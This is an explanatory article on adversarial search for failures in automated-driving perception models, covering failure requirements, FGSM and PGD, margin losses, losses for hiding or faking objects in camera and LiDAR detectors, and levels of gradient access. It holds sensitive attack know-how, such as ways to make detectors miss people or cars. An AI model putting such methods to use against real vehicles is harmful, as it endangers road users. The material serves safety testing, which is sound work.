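# Adversarial search for failures in perception models, and its dependence on gradients

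## What it means to search for failures in a perception model

A perception model is a learned model that turns sensor data, such as a camera image or a laser scan, into labels or detected objects. Vehicles with automated driving functions depend on such models to recognise traffic signs and locate other road users. One way to test these models is adversarial search, in which an optimisation algorithm repeatedly alters an input, within limits set by the tester, until the model's output is wrong. Most versions of the search follow a gradient, which is a list of how fast the model's error changes with each input value. Two research groups arrived at this method independently in 2013, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One of the groups showed that deep networks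 for image classification could fail after changes too small for a person to notice.

*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual design of an automated driving system. Sensors send data to a perception module, a planning module computes a trajectory from the perception module's output, and a control module converts the trajectory into steering and braking. Some systems use a single network for all of these steps. Adversarial search on a perception model tests only the perception step, so it does not show whether a wrong output there leads to a wrong movement of the vehicle.

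### Three models, by input and output

An image classifier takes an image and returns a score for each possible label. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) uses a traffic-sign classifier as its running example. Software converts the camera image into an array of numbers between 0 and 1, the model computes a probability for each kind of sign, and the car brakes if "stop" has the highest probability. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 3,072 input values.

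An object detector takes a whole camera frame and returns a list of rectangles, each with a label and a confidence score. A color frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels has about 2.76 million input values. A detector can fail in more ways than a classifier, since it can miss an object, report one that is not there, or put the rectangle in the wrong place.

A LiDAR sensor sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Each scan yields a point cloud, the set of 3D points from which light came back. A LiDAR detector takes this point cloud and returns 3D boxes, each with a position, a size and a heading. If a scan has 30,000 points, each with three coordinates and a brightness, the input has 120,000 values. The number of points varies from scan to scan, so a search can add and delete points as well as move them.

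Inputs of these example sizes have too many variants to test one by one, so a search needs an optimisation algorithm. Even if the search could only raise or lower each value by one fixed step, the small sign image would have $2^{3072}$ variants.

A tester can also search over far fewer numbers than the model takes as input. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network that detects runways from an approaching aircraft. They varied only the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway, and used a simulator to render the image for each pair of values.

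### What counts as a failure

A failure input is an allowed input on which the model's output violates a stated requirement. Somebody has to fix three things before the search can start. One is the requirement itself, for instance that a stop sign gets the label "stop". Another is the perturbation set, meaning the changes to an input that the search may make, such as small pixel changes, a sticker on a sign, or added LiDAR points. The last is a test that decides whether a given output violates the requirement. Write $x$ for the original input, $S(x)$ for all the versions of it that the perturbation set allows, and $h$ for the model. A failure input is then any $x'$ in $S(x)$ for which $h(x')$ violates the requirement. A common choice for images lets every pixel value move by at most some small amount $\delta$:

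$$S(x)=\{x' : |x'_i-x_i|\le\delta \ \text{for every } i\}$$

The test needs the correct answer for each input. For a photograph, a person supplies the label once. If no change in the perturbation set can turn a stop sign into anything else, that label holds for every variant, and a program can check a million variants without going back to the person. In a simulator, no person has to supply the label, because the program placed the runway or the car itself.

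A search might cover a stop sign until no person could read it, after which the model outputs "speed limit". Goodfellow and colleagues exclude this case because they allow only changes that leave a human observer able to recognise the object. They also point out that if somebody paints a yield symbol onto a stop sign, the model ought to output "yield". If the model is required to name the sign a person would read, the covered sign has no right answer and so cannot be a failure input. It would be one under a different requirement, for example that the model report "unreadable" whenever nobody could read the sign. A developer might well want that requirement, because drivers do meet signs covered in snow.

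However, a program cannot ask a human observer at every step, so it checks a numerical limit such as $\delta$, which only roughly approximates human judgement. If the limit is too high, the search accepts images that nobody could label. A low limit excludes a sign tilted by ten degrees, which anyone can read, because the tilt changes a large share of its pixel values.

A correct label with very low confidence is harder to count as a pass or a failure. Suppose the model gives the correct label, "stop", a score of 0.36 and "yield" 0.34, with the other labels sharing the rest. The model passes if the requirement is only that the top label be correct, but fails if the correct label must score at least 0.8. Goodfellow and colleagues list lowering a model's confidence as one of the attacker's goals, alongside outright misclassification. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of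 Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes a measure called robustness, which is large when a system satisfies a requirement comfortably, small but positive when it comes close to a violation, and negative once it has violated the requirement. For the classifier, the gap between the scores of the correct label and the best wrong one could serve as this measure. Here the gap is only 0.02, so the model is close to misclassifying the input, which makes that input a good place to continue the search.

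For detectors, someone has to choose how large an error counts as a failure. In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) searched for failures in a system that detects vehicles in LiDAR scans, tracks them over time and predicts their paths. They counted a tracking failure when the system lost a vehicle or placed it more than 2 m from its true position, and a prediction failure when the predicted path ended more than 15 m from the true one. They wrote that, in practice, vehicle manufacturers and policy makers should set such thresholds.

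Sometimes the model is already wrong on the unchanged input. Strictly speaking, that input is a failure input, since a change of zero is normally allowed, but it would be odd to credit the search with it. Goodfellow and colleagues start from inputs that the model classifies correctly, and Delecki and colleagues, in their experiments with simulated rain, disregarded failures that already occurred on the undisturbed data.

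### Three tasks of safety validation

Engineers who test aircraft and vehicles face a more general form of the same problem, in which a system acts over time in an environment that disturbs it. Corso and colleagues divide the work into three tasks. Let $d$ be a disturbance (or a sequence of them), $p(d)$ its probability density in the real environment, $f(d)$ the resulting behaviour, and $\psi$ the behaviour the requirement permits.

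Falsification means finding any one disturbance that makes the system violate its requirement:

$$\text{find } d \ \text{ such that } \ f(d)\notin\psi$$

Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability under a model of real disturbances:

$$\arg\max_{d}\ p(d)\quad\text{such that}\quad f(d)\notin\psi$$

Failure probability estimation asks how often disturbances from the real environment lead to a violation. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and the average runs over disturbances with density $p$:

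$$P_{\text{fail}}=\mathbb{E}_{d\sim p}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(d)\notin\psi\}\big]$$

Adversarial search is falsification. The disturbance is a change from the perturbation set, $f$ is in the simplest case a single pass through the perception model, and $p$ is not used. To guide the search, Corso and colleagues use a cost function $c(d)$ that is at or above a threshold if and only if the system meets its requirement. The searcher minimises $c$ and stops when it drops below the threshold. Any failure counts, however improbable, and finding one does not provide an estimate of $P_{\text{fail}}$.

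An experiment by Delecki and colleagues shows how different the results of the first two tasks can be. They picked one car in a recorded scene and assumed that each LiDAR point on it vanishes independently with probability 0.1. If $n$ of $m$ points vanish, the likelihood of losing exactly those points is $0.1^{n}\times0.9^{m-n}$, so every further missing point divides it by nine. A modified version of an existing attack deleted points at every time step, and the detector never found the car. Their own method, which searched for likely failures, deleted nothing until late in the sequence and then removed 15 points from the front of the car. The detected heading changed by almost 180 degrees, and the system predicted that the car would drive the opposite way. Both methods falsified the system, but the second found a more likely failure.

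One popular form of adversarial search looks for the smallest change that makes the model fail. This is also the most likely change that does so if the real disturbance is independent Gaussian noise of equal strength on every pixel, because the probability density of such noise falls as its overall (Euclidean) size grows. Rain, glare and dirt don't follow this distribution, so a small change isn't necessarily a likely one.

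Moss and colleagues observe that the third task, estimating the probability of failure, includes the other two, because anyone who does it by sampling also collects failures and can pick out the most likely among them. A later textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, *Algorithms for Validation*, still distinguishes falsification from failure probability estimation among its methods of failure analysis.

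### Four meanings of "adversarial learning"

Papers on driving safety often speak of "adversarial learning", and the phrase can refer to four different procedures.

| Procedure | What the optimisation adjusts | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial search | An input, with the perception model fixed | A failure input |
| Training an adversary | A second model, with the perception model fixed | A source of many failure inputs |
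| Adversarial training | The perception model itself | A model that resists the failures used in training |
| Generative adversarial network | Two networks, in competition with each other | Artificial data that resemble a training set |

*VATLD* (2020), which presents a visual tool for assessing traffic light detectors, calls attacks on a finished detector "adversarial learning methods", although the detector learns nothing from them. *Deep Learning Serves Traffic Safety Analysis* (2022), a review, groups both attacks and defences under adversarial learning. A reader therefore has to check what the optimisation changes in each paper.

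*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses a trained adversary to test a simulated car at a four-way intersection with one other vehicle. The adversary is a diffusion model, a type of model often used to generate images, and it learned to produce sequences of observation errors that end in a collision. The argument for training a model is that failures are rare and take several different forms, so a collection of individual cases may miss some of them.

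Adversarial training puts a search inside the training of the perception model. With $\theta$ for the model's weights, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, it solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)}L(\theta;x',y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is an adversarial search with the weights held fixed, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to the inputs the search finds. Vassilev and colleagues count the method among the few defences that have held up, though it requires a lot of computation for training and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered data.

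In a generative adversarial network, the opponent is part of the training procedure. One network produces artificial data and the other is trained to distinguish it from real data, and the process need not involve testing a perception model. Delecki and colleagues mention that researchers have also used these networks to generate attacks on object detectors, in which case the generating network serves as a trained adversary.

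### Access, medium and success rate

A white-box search can use the model's internals, mainly its architecture and weights. A black-box search can only submit inputs and record the outputs. A grey-box search has partial access, for instance to the architecture but not the weights. Security researchers and safety engineers use these terms differently. Vassilev and colleagues use them to describe what an attacker knows. Corso and colleagues also call a system a black box when it is too complex to reason about explicitly, and they include large neural networks even when all the weights are known. A sign classifier whose gradient is available can therefore be called a white box in a security paper and a black box in a paper on safety validation. Here the terms refer only to what the search can use.

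A developer testing its own model and an outside attacker run the same search with different access. The developer has the weights, while the attacker may only be able to query the model or work with a different one. Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason for white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst-case adversary, and a developer who wants to find failures before anyone else does has good reason to use all its access.

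Perturbations can also be digital or physical. A digital perturbation changes the sensor's data after it has been recorded. A physical perturbation changes the scene itself, for example with a sticker on a sign, so it has to work through the sensor at whatever distance, angle and light the vehicle encounters. Much research on failures with physical causes uses digital perturbations. For example, Delecki and colleagues used a physics-based model of rain to remove, scatter and blur points in scans recorded on clear days.

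Researchers usually summarize such a study by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the intended failure. The rate depends on how they define success. A targeted attack, which must produce a label chosen in advance, will normally have a lower rate on the same images than an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label. Leaving out inputs that the model already got wrong also changes the rate.

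Delecki and colleagues tested one perception system on 123 recorded scenes and obtained very different failure rates. With simulated rain of 5 to 15 mm per hour, their search found tracking or prediction failures at a rate of 31.7%. The rate was 29.3% when only prediction failures counted. Heavier rain, of 20 to 40 mm per hour, raised the combined rate to 51.2%, while random sampling of the milder rain gave 22.1%. An attack that deletes the points most important to the detector, without the constraint of a weather model, produced a failure rate of 69.1%. None of these figures, including the one from random sampling, estimates $P_{\text{fail}}$, because the experimenters chose the rain intensity.

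## How a gradient leads to a failure input

An optimisation algorithm needs some indication of which changes to an image bring the model closer to an error. The loss can provide this because it changes more gradually than the classifier's output label, which may be "stop" for an image and nearly every slightly altered copy of it. For classifiers, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The cross-entropy is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, and 0.69 when the probability is 0.5.

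Adversarial search therefore looks for the allowed input with the highest loss:

$$\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta;x',y)$$

A high loss is only a proxy for a failure, so the searcher still has to check each candidate against the requirement. Suppose a model's top two scores for an image of a stop sign are 0.36 for "stop" and 0.34 for "yield". The loss is 1.02, although the model labels the image correctly. On another image of a stop sign, it gives "stop" 0.45 and "yield" 0.50, so the label is wrong even though the loss is only 0.80.

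### The input gradient

Training and adversarial search both use derivatives of the loss. Training uses the weight gradient $\nabla_\theta L$, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, to adjust the weights and lower the loss over many inputs. Adversarial search keeps the weights fixed and uses the input gradient $\nabla_x L$, the rate at which the loss changes with each value in a single input. For a 32 by 32 colour image, the input gradient has 3,072 numbers.

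A searcher could estimate these numbers by changing one input value at a time and running the model again, but that takes 3,072 extra runs for the small image and about 2.76 million for a 1,280 by 720 camera frame. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes the weight gradient in training, gives all of them exactly (up to rounding) in one forward and one backward pass. Write the network as a chain of layers, with $h_0=x$ and $h_k=F_k(h_{k-1})$. The forward pass computes and stores every $h_k$. The backward pass starts from the derivative of the loss with respect to the last layer's output and applies the chain rule one layer at a time:

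$$\nabla_{h_{k-1}}L = J_k^{\top}\,\nabla_{h_k}L$$

Here $J_k$ contains the derivatives of layer $k$'s outputs with respect to its inputs. After the first layer's step, the result is $\nabla_{h_0}L$, the input gradient. One pass is enough for any number of input values because the loss is a single number, so the algorithm carries only one list of derivatives back through the network. Training does the same calculation but normally doesn't need the last step, from the first layer back to the pixels.

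### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the input gradient into a failure search with a single step. For a small change $\eta$, the loss is approximately

$$L(\theta;x+\eta,y)\approx L(\theta;x,y)+\sum_i \eta_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

If every $\eta_i$ must lie between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, the sum is largest when each one takes its full size and the sign of its own derivative. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

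$$x' = x+\delta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta;x,y)\big)$$

A pixel with a tiny derivative changes as much as one with a large derivative, because the limit applies to each pixel separately and changing one less would not allow another to change more. If the limit were on the total Euclidean size of the change, the best step would be proportional to the gradient.

The method worked on most of the models that Goodfellow and colleagues tried. On MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, they allowed each pixel value to change by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves the digits readable. A maxout network, a type of deep network, misclassified 89.4% of the altered test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they made the network GoogLeNet give a picture a different label by changing each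 value by 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can store.

### A linear classifier, worked through

A linear model shows why such small changes can have such a large effect. In this example, a classifier outputs "stop" when the score $s(x)=w\cdot x+b$ is above zero. It has $n=3{,}072$ inputs, each with a weight of either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$. The unaltered image scores 0.5, which is the classifier's margin. The search may change each input by up to 0.03, a little under eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image.

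The gradient of the score is $w$ at every point, so the approximation behind FGSM is exact here. To lower the score, the search subtracts 0.03 from each input with a positive weight and adds 0.03 to each input with a negative one. Every input then contributes $-0.0003$. If no pixel is so dark or bright that it runs out of range, the total is

$$\Delta s=-\delta\sum_i|w_i| = -0.03\times0.01\times3072\approx-0.92$$

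The score falls from 0.5 to about $-0.42$, and the classifier no longer outputs "stop". Changes of 0.0163 per input, just over four brightness steps, would have been enough.

Now suppose the tester changes every input by the same 0.03 but picks each sign by tossing a coin. Each input contributes $+0.0003$ or $-0.0003$ with equal probability, so the average shift is zero. The variances of independent contributions add up, which gives a standard deviation of

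$$\delta\,m\sqrt{n}=0.03\times0.01\times\sqrt{3072}\approx0.017$$

where $m$ is the size of a weight. To cross the margin, the random change would have to produce a shift of 30 standard deviations. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, the probability of that is below $10^{-196}$. The two kinds of change differ in effect by a factor of

$$\frac{\delta m n}{\delta m\sqrt n}=\sqrt n\approx55$$

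For the camera frame, with its 2.76 million values, the factor would be about 1,660. If the weights differ in size, the factor becomes $\sum_i|w_i|\,/\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, which is never more than $\sqrt n$ and is about $0.8\sqrt n$ for weights that follow a bell curve.

The search can also succeed with many signs wrong. In the example, 2,370 correct signs out of 3,072 (77%) are enough to cross the margin, so a rough estimate of the gradient may work.

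Goodfellow and colleagues found the same difference between noise and aligned changes in real models. A logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, confused 3s and 7s in 1.6% of unaltered images and in 99% of images altered by FGSM with changes of 0.25. They also trained two maxout networks on images with random noise of this size. These networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM inputs, about the same as the 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Training on FGSM inputs reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

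Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it explains most failures of deep networks, because designers build these networks from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. They plotted the logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities, for one image as they moved it along the FGSM direction, and the curves consisted of straight pieces. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tested 1,000 images from each of two datasets and found that the logit of the wrong label rose almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its failure input, with a correlation above 0.9.

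*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation more strictly. Many networks are exactly linear within separate regions of the input space, so if the explanation held literally, an image and its FGSM version should lie in the same region. They did not, and the FGSM direction crossed more region boundaries than a random direction did. The paper concludes that this refutes the explanation's basic assumption, but it refutes only the literal version. A network's output can still change almost linearly along a path through many regions if their slopes are similar. A gradient step needs only this near-linearity, which Carlini and Wagner measured.

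The arithmetic assumes that the weights stay the same size as the number of inputs grows. If a model with four times as many inputs has weights a quarter of the size, aligned changes shift its score no further than before, although their advantage over noise still doubles. The example also doesn't show that deep networks must fail in this way. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can represent a function that stays constant around each training image and still separates the labels. Ordinary training doesn't produce such a function, and the example doesn't explain why. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) offers a rival account based on how the boundary between two labels is tilted relative to the data.

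### Many steps: projected gradient descent

In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so signs that were right at the start can be wrong further along. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard search for adversarial training. Each step has the form

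$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta;x_t,y)\big)\Big)$$

with step size $\alpha$. The method keeps the name "descent" although it climbs, because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.

The symbol $\Pi$ stands for the projection, which replaces a point outside the perturbation set with the nearest point inside it. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, projection is the same as clipping. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.40 in the original image, the limit is 0.03 and the step size is 0.01. The pixel may then range from 0.37 to 0.43. If it starts at 0.415 and its derivative stays positive, it moves to 0.425, then to 0.435, which the projection clips to 0.43. It stays there until the derivative becomes negative, and the next step then moves it to 0.42. FGSM takes only one step, so it cannot make this correction. A second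 clip keeps every pixel between 0 and 1.

Carlini and Wagner warn that clipping can work poorly with optimisers that use momentum, because it changes the input in a way that the momentum does not reflect. They preferred to write each pixel as a function that cannot leave the range from 0 to 1. An image file stores brightness in whole steps, so the searcher also has to round the result and check that the model still fails. Rounding matters most when the change to the image is very small.

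PGD can end at a local maximum, a point where no small change raises the loss although a higher value exists elsewhere in the perturbation set. Researchers therefore run it several times from random starting points and keep the result with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. The runs ended at many points far apart from each other, but the final losses for each image were close together and had no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other method relying only on the gradient would find much higher losses. They acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could still exist, and they tested only these two datasets.

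When the search should stop depends on its purpose. For falsification, it can stop at the first input that violates the requirement. Adversarial training needs inputs with high loss, not just inputs that fail, so it usually runs the search for a fixed number of steps. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2 brightness levels each and limited the total change to each pixel value to 8 levels, which is close to the 0.03 in the linear example.

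They measured what the extra effort finds on an MNIST network that had already been adversarially trained, with the change to each pixel limited to 0.3.

| Search on the MNIST network | Steps | Random starts | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | – | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

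FGSM alone found errors on 4.4% of the images, while the longest search found errors on 10.7%. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, where the network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Mądry and colleagues also found that, with large limits, networks trained only on FGSM inputs had no resistance to PGD. With small limits, the loss was often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same inputs as PGD. In their survey *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, Yan and Yin (2025) still describe PGD as the de facto gradient-based attack.

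### Choosing the loss

The searches so far are untargeted, since they raise the loss for the correct label $y$. A targeted search lowers the loss for its chosen label $t$ instead, so the step changes sign:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x_t-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta;x_t,t)\big)\Big)$$

(The subscript $t$ counts steps here, while the $t$ inside the loss is the target label.) A tester concerned about a particular error, such as confusing a stop sign with a speed limit sign, needs the targeted form. Targeted results depend on the choice of target, so Carlini and Wagner report separate results for the easiest target, the hardest target and a random target.

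Cross-entropy can fail as a search loss when the model is very confident. Its derivative with respect to the logit of label $i$ is $p_i$ for a wrong label and $p_y-1$ for the correct one, where $p_i$ is the probability of label $i$. As $p_y$ approaches 1, these derivatives all shrink towards zero. FGSM and PGD use only the signs of the gradient, so a small gradient doesn't hurt them, but when the computer rounds the loss to exactly zero, the gradient is zero too and has no signs to use. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) found this problem on two small networks. A search that used the logits directly succeeded on every image, and the images on which a cross-entropy version failed were those with zero loss.

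Carlini and Wagner's answer was the margin loss, which compares logits. Let $Z_i(x')$ be the logit of label $i$. For a target label $t$ they minimise

$$f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\;-\kappa\Big)$$

The inner difference is positive until the target label has the highest score, and then it becomes negative. The constant $\kappa$ sets the margin by which the target must lead before the loss stops falling. With $\kappa=0$, the loss stops falling as soon as the label changes to the target. The untargeted version maximises $\max_{i\ne y}Z_i(x')-Z_y(x')$, which is positive exactly when the model is wrong. This loss would rank the actual failure first of the two images with "stop" at 0.36 and 0.45.

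Their search also differs from PGD in what it optimises. It has no fixed limit on the change and looks for the smallest change that makes the model fail, by minimising

$$\|x'-x\|+c\,f(x')$$

where $c$ balances the size of the change against the loss. Once the target label wins by $\kappa$, the second term is constant and all further progress goes into shrinking the change. In the linear example, with the largest change to any one input as the measure of size, this search would end at 0.0163, while FGSM would use the full 0.03.

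Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on 1,000 MNIST cases and found that the best and worst differed by a factor of three in the quality of the inputs they produced. For random targets, the margin loss on logits always succeeded, while the same formula applied to probabilities succeeded in 44% to 74% of cases, depending on how the search kept pixels within range. Cross-entropy also always succeeded but needed larger changes, which they attributed to the constant $c$. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss was about one millionth at the original image and about one half near the failure input, so a $c$ large enough to start the search was far too large later.

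PGD involves no such balance, and the margin loss gave it no clear advantage. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on their adversarially trained networks, accuracy on MNIST was 94.0% with the margin loss and 93.2% with cross-entropy, using the same number of steps. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 46.8% after 30 steps with the margin loss and 45.8% after 20 steps with cross-entropy. Later evaluations therefore combine several searches. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) describes one such combination, AutoAttack, which runs PGD variants with two losses, a search for small changes, and a search that uses no gradients.

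### The loss for an object detector

A classifier computes one set of scores for the whole image, while a detector scores many candidate boxes and then reduces them to a short list. According to *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), for example, YOLO v2 divides the image into 361 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 1,805 candidates in total. Many of them overlap on the same object, so a filter called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box and removes other boxes with the same label that overlap it too much.

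This filter makes it hard to hide an object. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim et al., 2019) explains that if the search pushes only the best box below the detection threshold, the filter picks another one and the detector still reports the object. To hide the object, a single change to the image has to push every candidate box on it below the threshold.

The linear example shows how this makes the attack harder. Suppose three candidate boxes cover the sign, each with a score of 0.5 and 3,072 weights of size 0.01, and the weights' signs are unrelated from box to box. The change that most lowers the sum of the three scores moves each input against the majority sign of its three weights. This lowers any one box's score on about three quarters of the inputs and raises it on the rest, so each score falls by 0.46, half of the 0.92 possible for a single box. All three scores stay just above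 zero, although the same limit would have defeated any one box alone. With 20 unrelated boxes, each score would fall by only about 0.16. Real candidates on one object share most of their pixels and much of the network's computation, so their gradients should agree far more than this, but the search still has to find one change that works for all of them.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, handled the problem by adding up a margin over all candidates. If $Z_{n,i}$ is the logit of label $i$ for candidate $n$, $l_n$ the correct label and $l'_n$ a wrong one chosen in advance, they minimise

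$$\sum_{n}\big(Z_{n,l_n}(x')-Z_{n,l'_n}(x')\big)$$

At each step, Xie and colleagues counted only the candidates that still had the correct label, and they stopped when none was left or after 150 steps. Two-stage detectors, in which one part of the network proposes boxes and another classifies them, were harder to fool because the altered image led the first part to propose new boxes, which the second could still classify correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore loosened the overlap filter during the search, which raised the average number of candidates from about 300 to about 3,000, so that nearly any new box would lie close to one that was already misclassified. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) used the same fix.

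On one version of the detector Faster R-CNN, the search reduced mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how well the boxes and labels match the true objects, from 69.14 to 5.92. When Xie and colleagues randomly shuffled the same perturbation and added it to the images, the score was 68.68. Shuffling kept the perturbation's values, so the failures must have come from the arrangement the gradient produced, not from size alone. The linear example made the same comparison between aligned and random changes, but here it was made on a real detector.

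A searcher might instead attack only the most confident box at each step, or treat all boxes equally. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) describes drawbacks of both choices for a search that also decides where on the object to make its changes. The most confident box keeps changing during the search, which makes it unstable, and most of the other boxes fit the object badly and pull the search towards poor positions. Wu and colleagues used a loss that falls between the two:

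$$\sum_i \max\{S_i(x')+1,\,0\}^2$$

Here $S_i$ is the score for an object being present in candidate $i$, and a positive score counts as a detection. Candidates scoring below $-1$ drop out of the sum and don't affect the search, and the square gives the highest scores the most weight. A patch optimised with this loss, averaged over many images and random views, lowered YOLO v2's average precision for people from 63.6 to 10.7 when software pasted it onto people in photographs. A plain grey patch lowered it to 48.0, so covering part of the body accounts for some of the drop.

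Other detector failures need other losses. *TOG* (2020) derives several from the detector's own training loss. To make objects vanish, the search lowers the loss for an image labelled as empty. To produce wrong labels, it lowers the loss for the detector's original boxes with their labels swapped. To create false objects, it raises the loss for the original output. The search needs to push only one candidate above the threshold to create a single false object. Flooding the output with false boxes is harder, because the filter removes overlapping ones. *Daedalus* (2019) therefore raises the confidence of the boxes while shrinking them and moving them apart, until the filter no longer treats them as duplicates.

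A detector's loss has parts for the label, the position of the box and the presence of an object, and the gradients of these parts can point in different directions. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) argues that a change derived from the label loss or the position loss alone is unlikely to damage both predictions, and uses the object-presence loss because it lies between the two.

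The size of the change needed to make a detector fail also depends on the perturbation set. Xie and colleagues could alter every pixel of a fixed image, and changes too small to see were enough. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) altered the pattern on the object itself and needed large, visible changes for the failure to persist as the camera approached.

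## What counts as access to a gradient

FGSM, PGD and the detector attacks all need an input gradient. To get one, a searcher needs access to the model, which the owner may refuse, and a usable derivative at every step between what the searcher varies and the loss. These requirements are independent, so a searcher with every weight may still lack a gradient.

Baidu's open-source driving platform Apollo meets only the first condition. Anyone can read its code, but Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, could not simply backpropagate through its LiDAR detector. Ordinary program code sorts the points into cells before the network processes them and groups the network's outputs into objects afterwards. The opposite case is a fully differentiable network that a company keeps private. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), who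 attacked models that predict the paths of road users, mention intellectual property as a reason for restricting access. Searchers without access usually replace the target with a surrogate model that they can read.

### Five levels of permission

| Access | What the searcher learns from one attempt |
|---|---|
| Weights and code | The output, and the gradient of any loss at any layer |
| Input gradients only | The slope of a loss that the model's owner chose |
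| Confidence scores | How far the output moved towards a failure |
| Final labels | Whether the output is wrong |
| Vehicle behaviour | Where the car went over a whole drive |

The top row is white-box access in the security sense. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, take this to include knowledge of any defence, but not of the random numbers the model draws at test time. Outsiders can sometimes get this level of access. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, point out that an attacker could buy or rent a car and reverse engineer its perception software, as others had already done with Tesla's Autopilot.

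A model's owner can also return gradients without releasing the weights. LiDAR-SHIELD, a project on LiDAR object detection, has separate services for outputs and gradients. Input gradients are enough for PGD, but the searcher cannot switch to a different loss, such as one based on logits, unless the service offers it. The searcher also cannot repair the model's internal steps. If one of those steps has a derivative of zero, the service correctly returns zeros, which give the search no direction to move in. With the weights and code, the searcher could replace that step with a smoother one.

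A searcher can still tell from confidence scores whether a small change helped, so it can use them to estimate gradients, though this takes many more runs. It can also use the scores to check steps computed on another model. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this in what it calls its black-box search, which takes each gradient step from a surrogate model and keeps it only if the loss on the target model falls.

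Final labels are less informative because most small changes don't alter them. At the lowest level, each attempt requires a whole drive, and the car's own steering corrections may hide the effect of a perception error.

### From a physical parameter to the loss

The input gradient gives the slope for each pixel or LiDAR point. A tester who varies the shape of an object or the position of a lamp needs the slope for those quantities instead. Let $p$ be such a parameter. A simulated sensor $R$ turns the scene into raw data, preprocessing $\Phi$ turns the data into the network's input, the network $M$ computes scores, and post-processing $\Psi$ selects boxes and tracks them. By the chain rule,

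$$\nabla_p L = J_R^{\top}\,J_\Phi^{\top}\,J_M^{\top}\,J_\Psi^{\top}\,\nabla_\Psi L$$

where each $J$ holds the derivatives of one step, as in backpropagation, and $\nabla_\Psi L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the final output. If any one of these matrices is zero, so is the whole product. The searcher needs the owner's permission only for the parts that belong to the owner. It can write $R$ itself and multiply its derivatives by the input gradient from the model.

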